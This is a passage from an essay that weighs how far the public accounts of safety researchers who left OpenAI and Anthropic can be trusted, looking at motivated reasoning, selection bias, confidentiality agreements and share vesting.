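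The example is set up so that Tom is wrong, but in real life nobody is told how much each event should count. OpenAI's refusal to give Leike's team extra chips could have been neglect of safety or ordinary budgeting. The events may also be connected. Kahn's sources blamed the refusals on Sutskever's absence after the board crisis, so treating the crisis and the refusals as separate bad news would count part of it twice. In a real case, Tom might be the better judge and Nina might be leaving too soon.

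How Tom treats good news would be more revealing. Suppose the company also does three reassuring things, each twice as likely if it is responsible as if it isn't. Three good events and three bad ones of the same strength should cancel out and leave his trust at 70%. But if he gives the good news full weight and keeps making excuses for the bad, his trust rises to 89%.

Leike seems to have avoided this mistake. He treated OpenAI's promise of computing power as strong evidence that the company was serious, and its failure to provide that power as strong evidence that it wasn't. Kokotajlo could easily have made the mistake in his conversation with Altman, because a chief executive's agreement is reassuring even if he would have agreed regardless of his intentions.

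### Objections to the leavers' accounts

People who resign might also want to defend their choice. If a student can talk himself into enjoying an hour of turning pegs, a researcher who has given up a good job can talk herself into thinking that her old employer was reckless. This objection is fair, but it rests on the same research that people use to accuse those who stay, so anyone who finds that research too weak to show that Hubinger is deceiving himself should also find it too weak to show that Coxon is.

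Several people who left also said things that made their decisions look less necessary. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. Hitzig didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and Brundage said most people who could work at OpenAI should. Someone who only wanted to justify leaving would have had no reason to volunteer any of this.

Other people have also confirmed some of the leavers' claims. Altman said that Leike was right, Kahn's sources confirmed that Leike's team had been short of computing power, and Hubinger and Marks supported much of Coxon's warning. But Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's account of the Bing test. Other people could confirm what a company did but not why someone left it, so the leavers' claims about their employers are more reliable than their claims about their own motives.

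The public record also leaves out people who left without complaint. Suppose 20 people leave a lab, five of them because of safety. If four of those five explain their reasons in public and only one of the other 15 does, safety accounts for 80% of the public explanations but only 25% of the departures. Something like this has almost certainly happened at OpenAI, where only a few of the safety researchers who left have explained their reasons at any length.

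People who left quietly weren't necessarily content, though. Saunders left quietly and began to criticise OpenAI only months later, and Sutskever praised Altman as he left. OpenAI's exit agreement may also have silenced some of the people who had the most to say. The record probably overstates how often safety was the reason for leaving, but nobody can say by how much.

Confidentiality makes it hard to check what the leavers say. Kokotajlo and others remained bound by agreements they had signed on joining, so their accounts often include few names, dates or documents. A reader can't tell whether a missing detail would have made the company look worse or better. The documents that have come out mostly support the leavers. The papers that Vox published showed that OpenAI had threatened people's equity, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the memo about Altman. But journalists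 and lawyers look for embarrassing documents, so records that reflect well on the companies are less likely to become public.

If a company thinks a former employee has misdescribed a decision, it could help outsiders judge the claim by releasing the employee from confidentiality on that point and publishing its own account. OpenAI has usually replied with general statements about its safety record, which leaves outsiders without an equally detailed account to compare with the complaint.

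A more cynical objection is that researchers tend to develop moral qualms just after their shares vest, as Mills presumed of the people who left before Coxon. Coxon and Kokotajlo are the clearest exceptions. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, and Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI equity.

The other cases are less clear. Technology companies commonly spread a new employee's first shares over four years. Adler left OpenAI after about four years, which fits the accusation, while Saunders and Leike left after about three, which fits it less well. None of them seems to have published the schedule for his own shares. Companies also tend to grant more shares over time, so leaving may always mean giving up some of them.

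Even if someone waited for her shares to vest before leaving, she might be sincere about her reasons. A researcher who loses faith in her company in March and leaves in June, when a large block vests, has worked there three more months for the money. That is a reason to think less of her courage, but her description of the company may still be accurate. Shares also continue to affect people after they vest. Markov, for example, risked lowering the value of his own OpenAI equity when he called its chief executive dishonest in a court filing.
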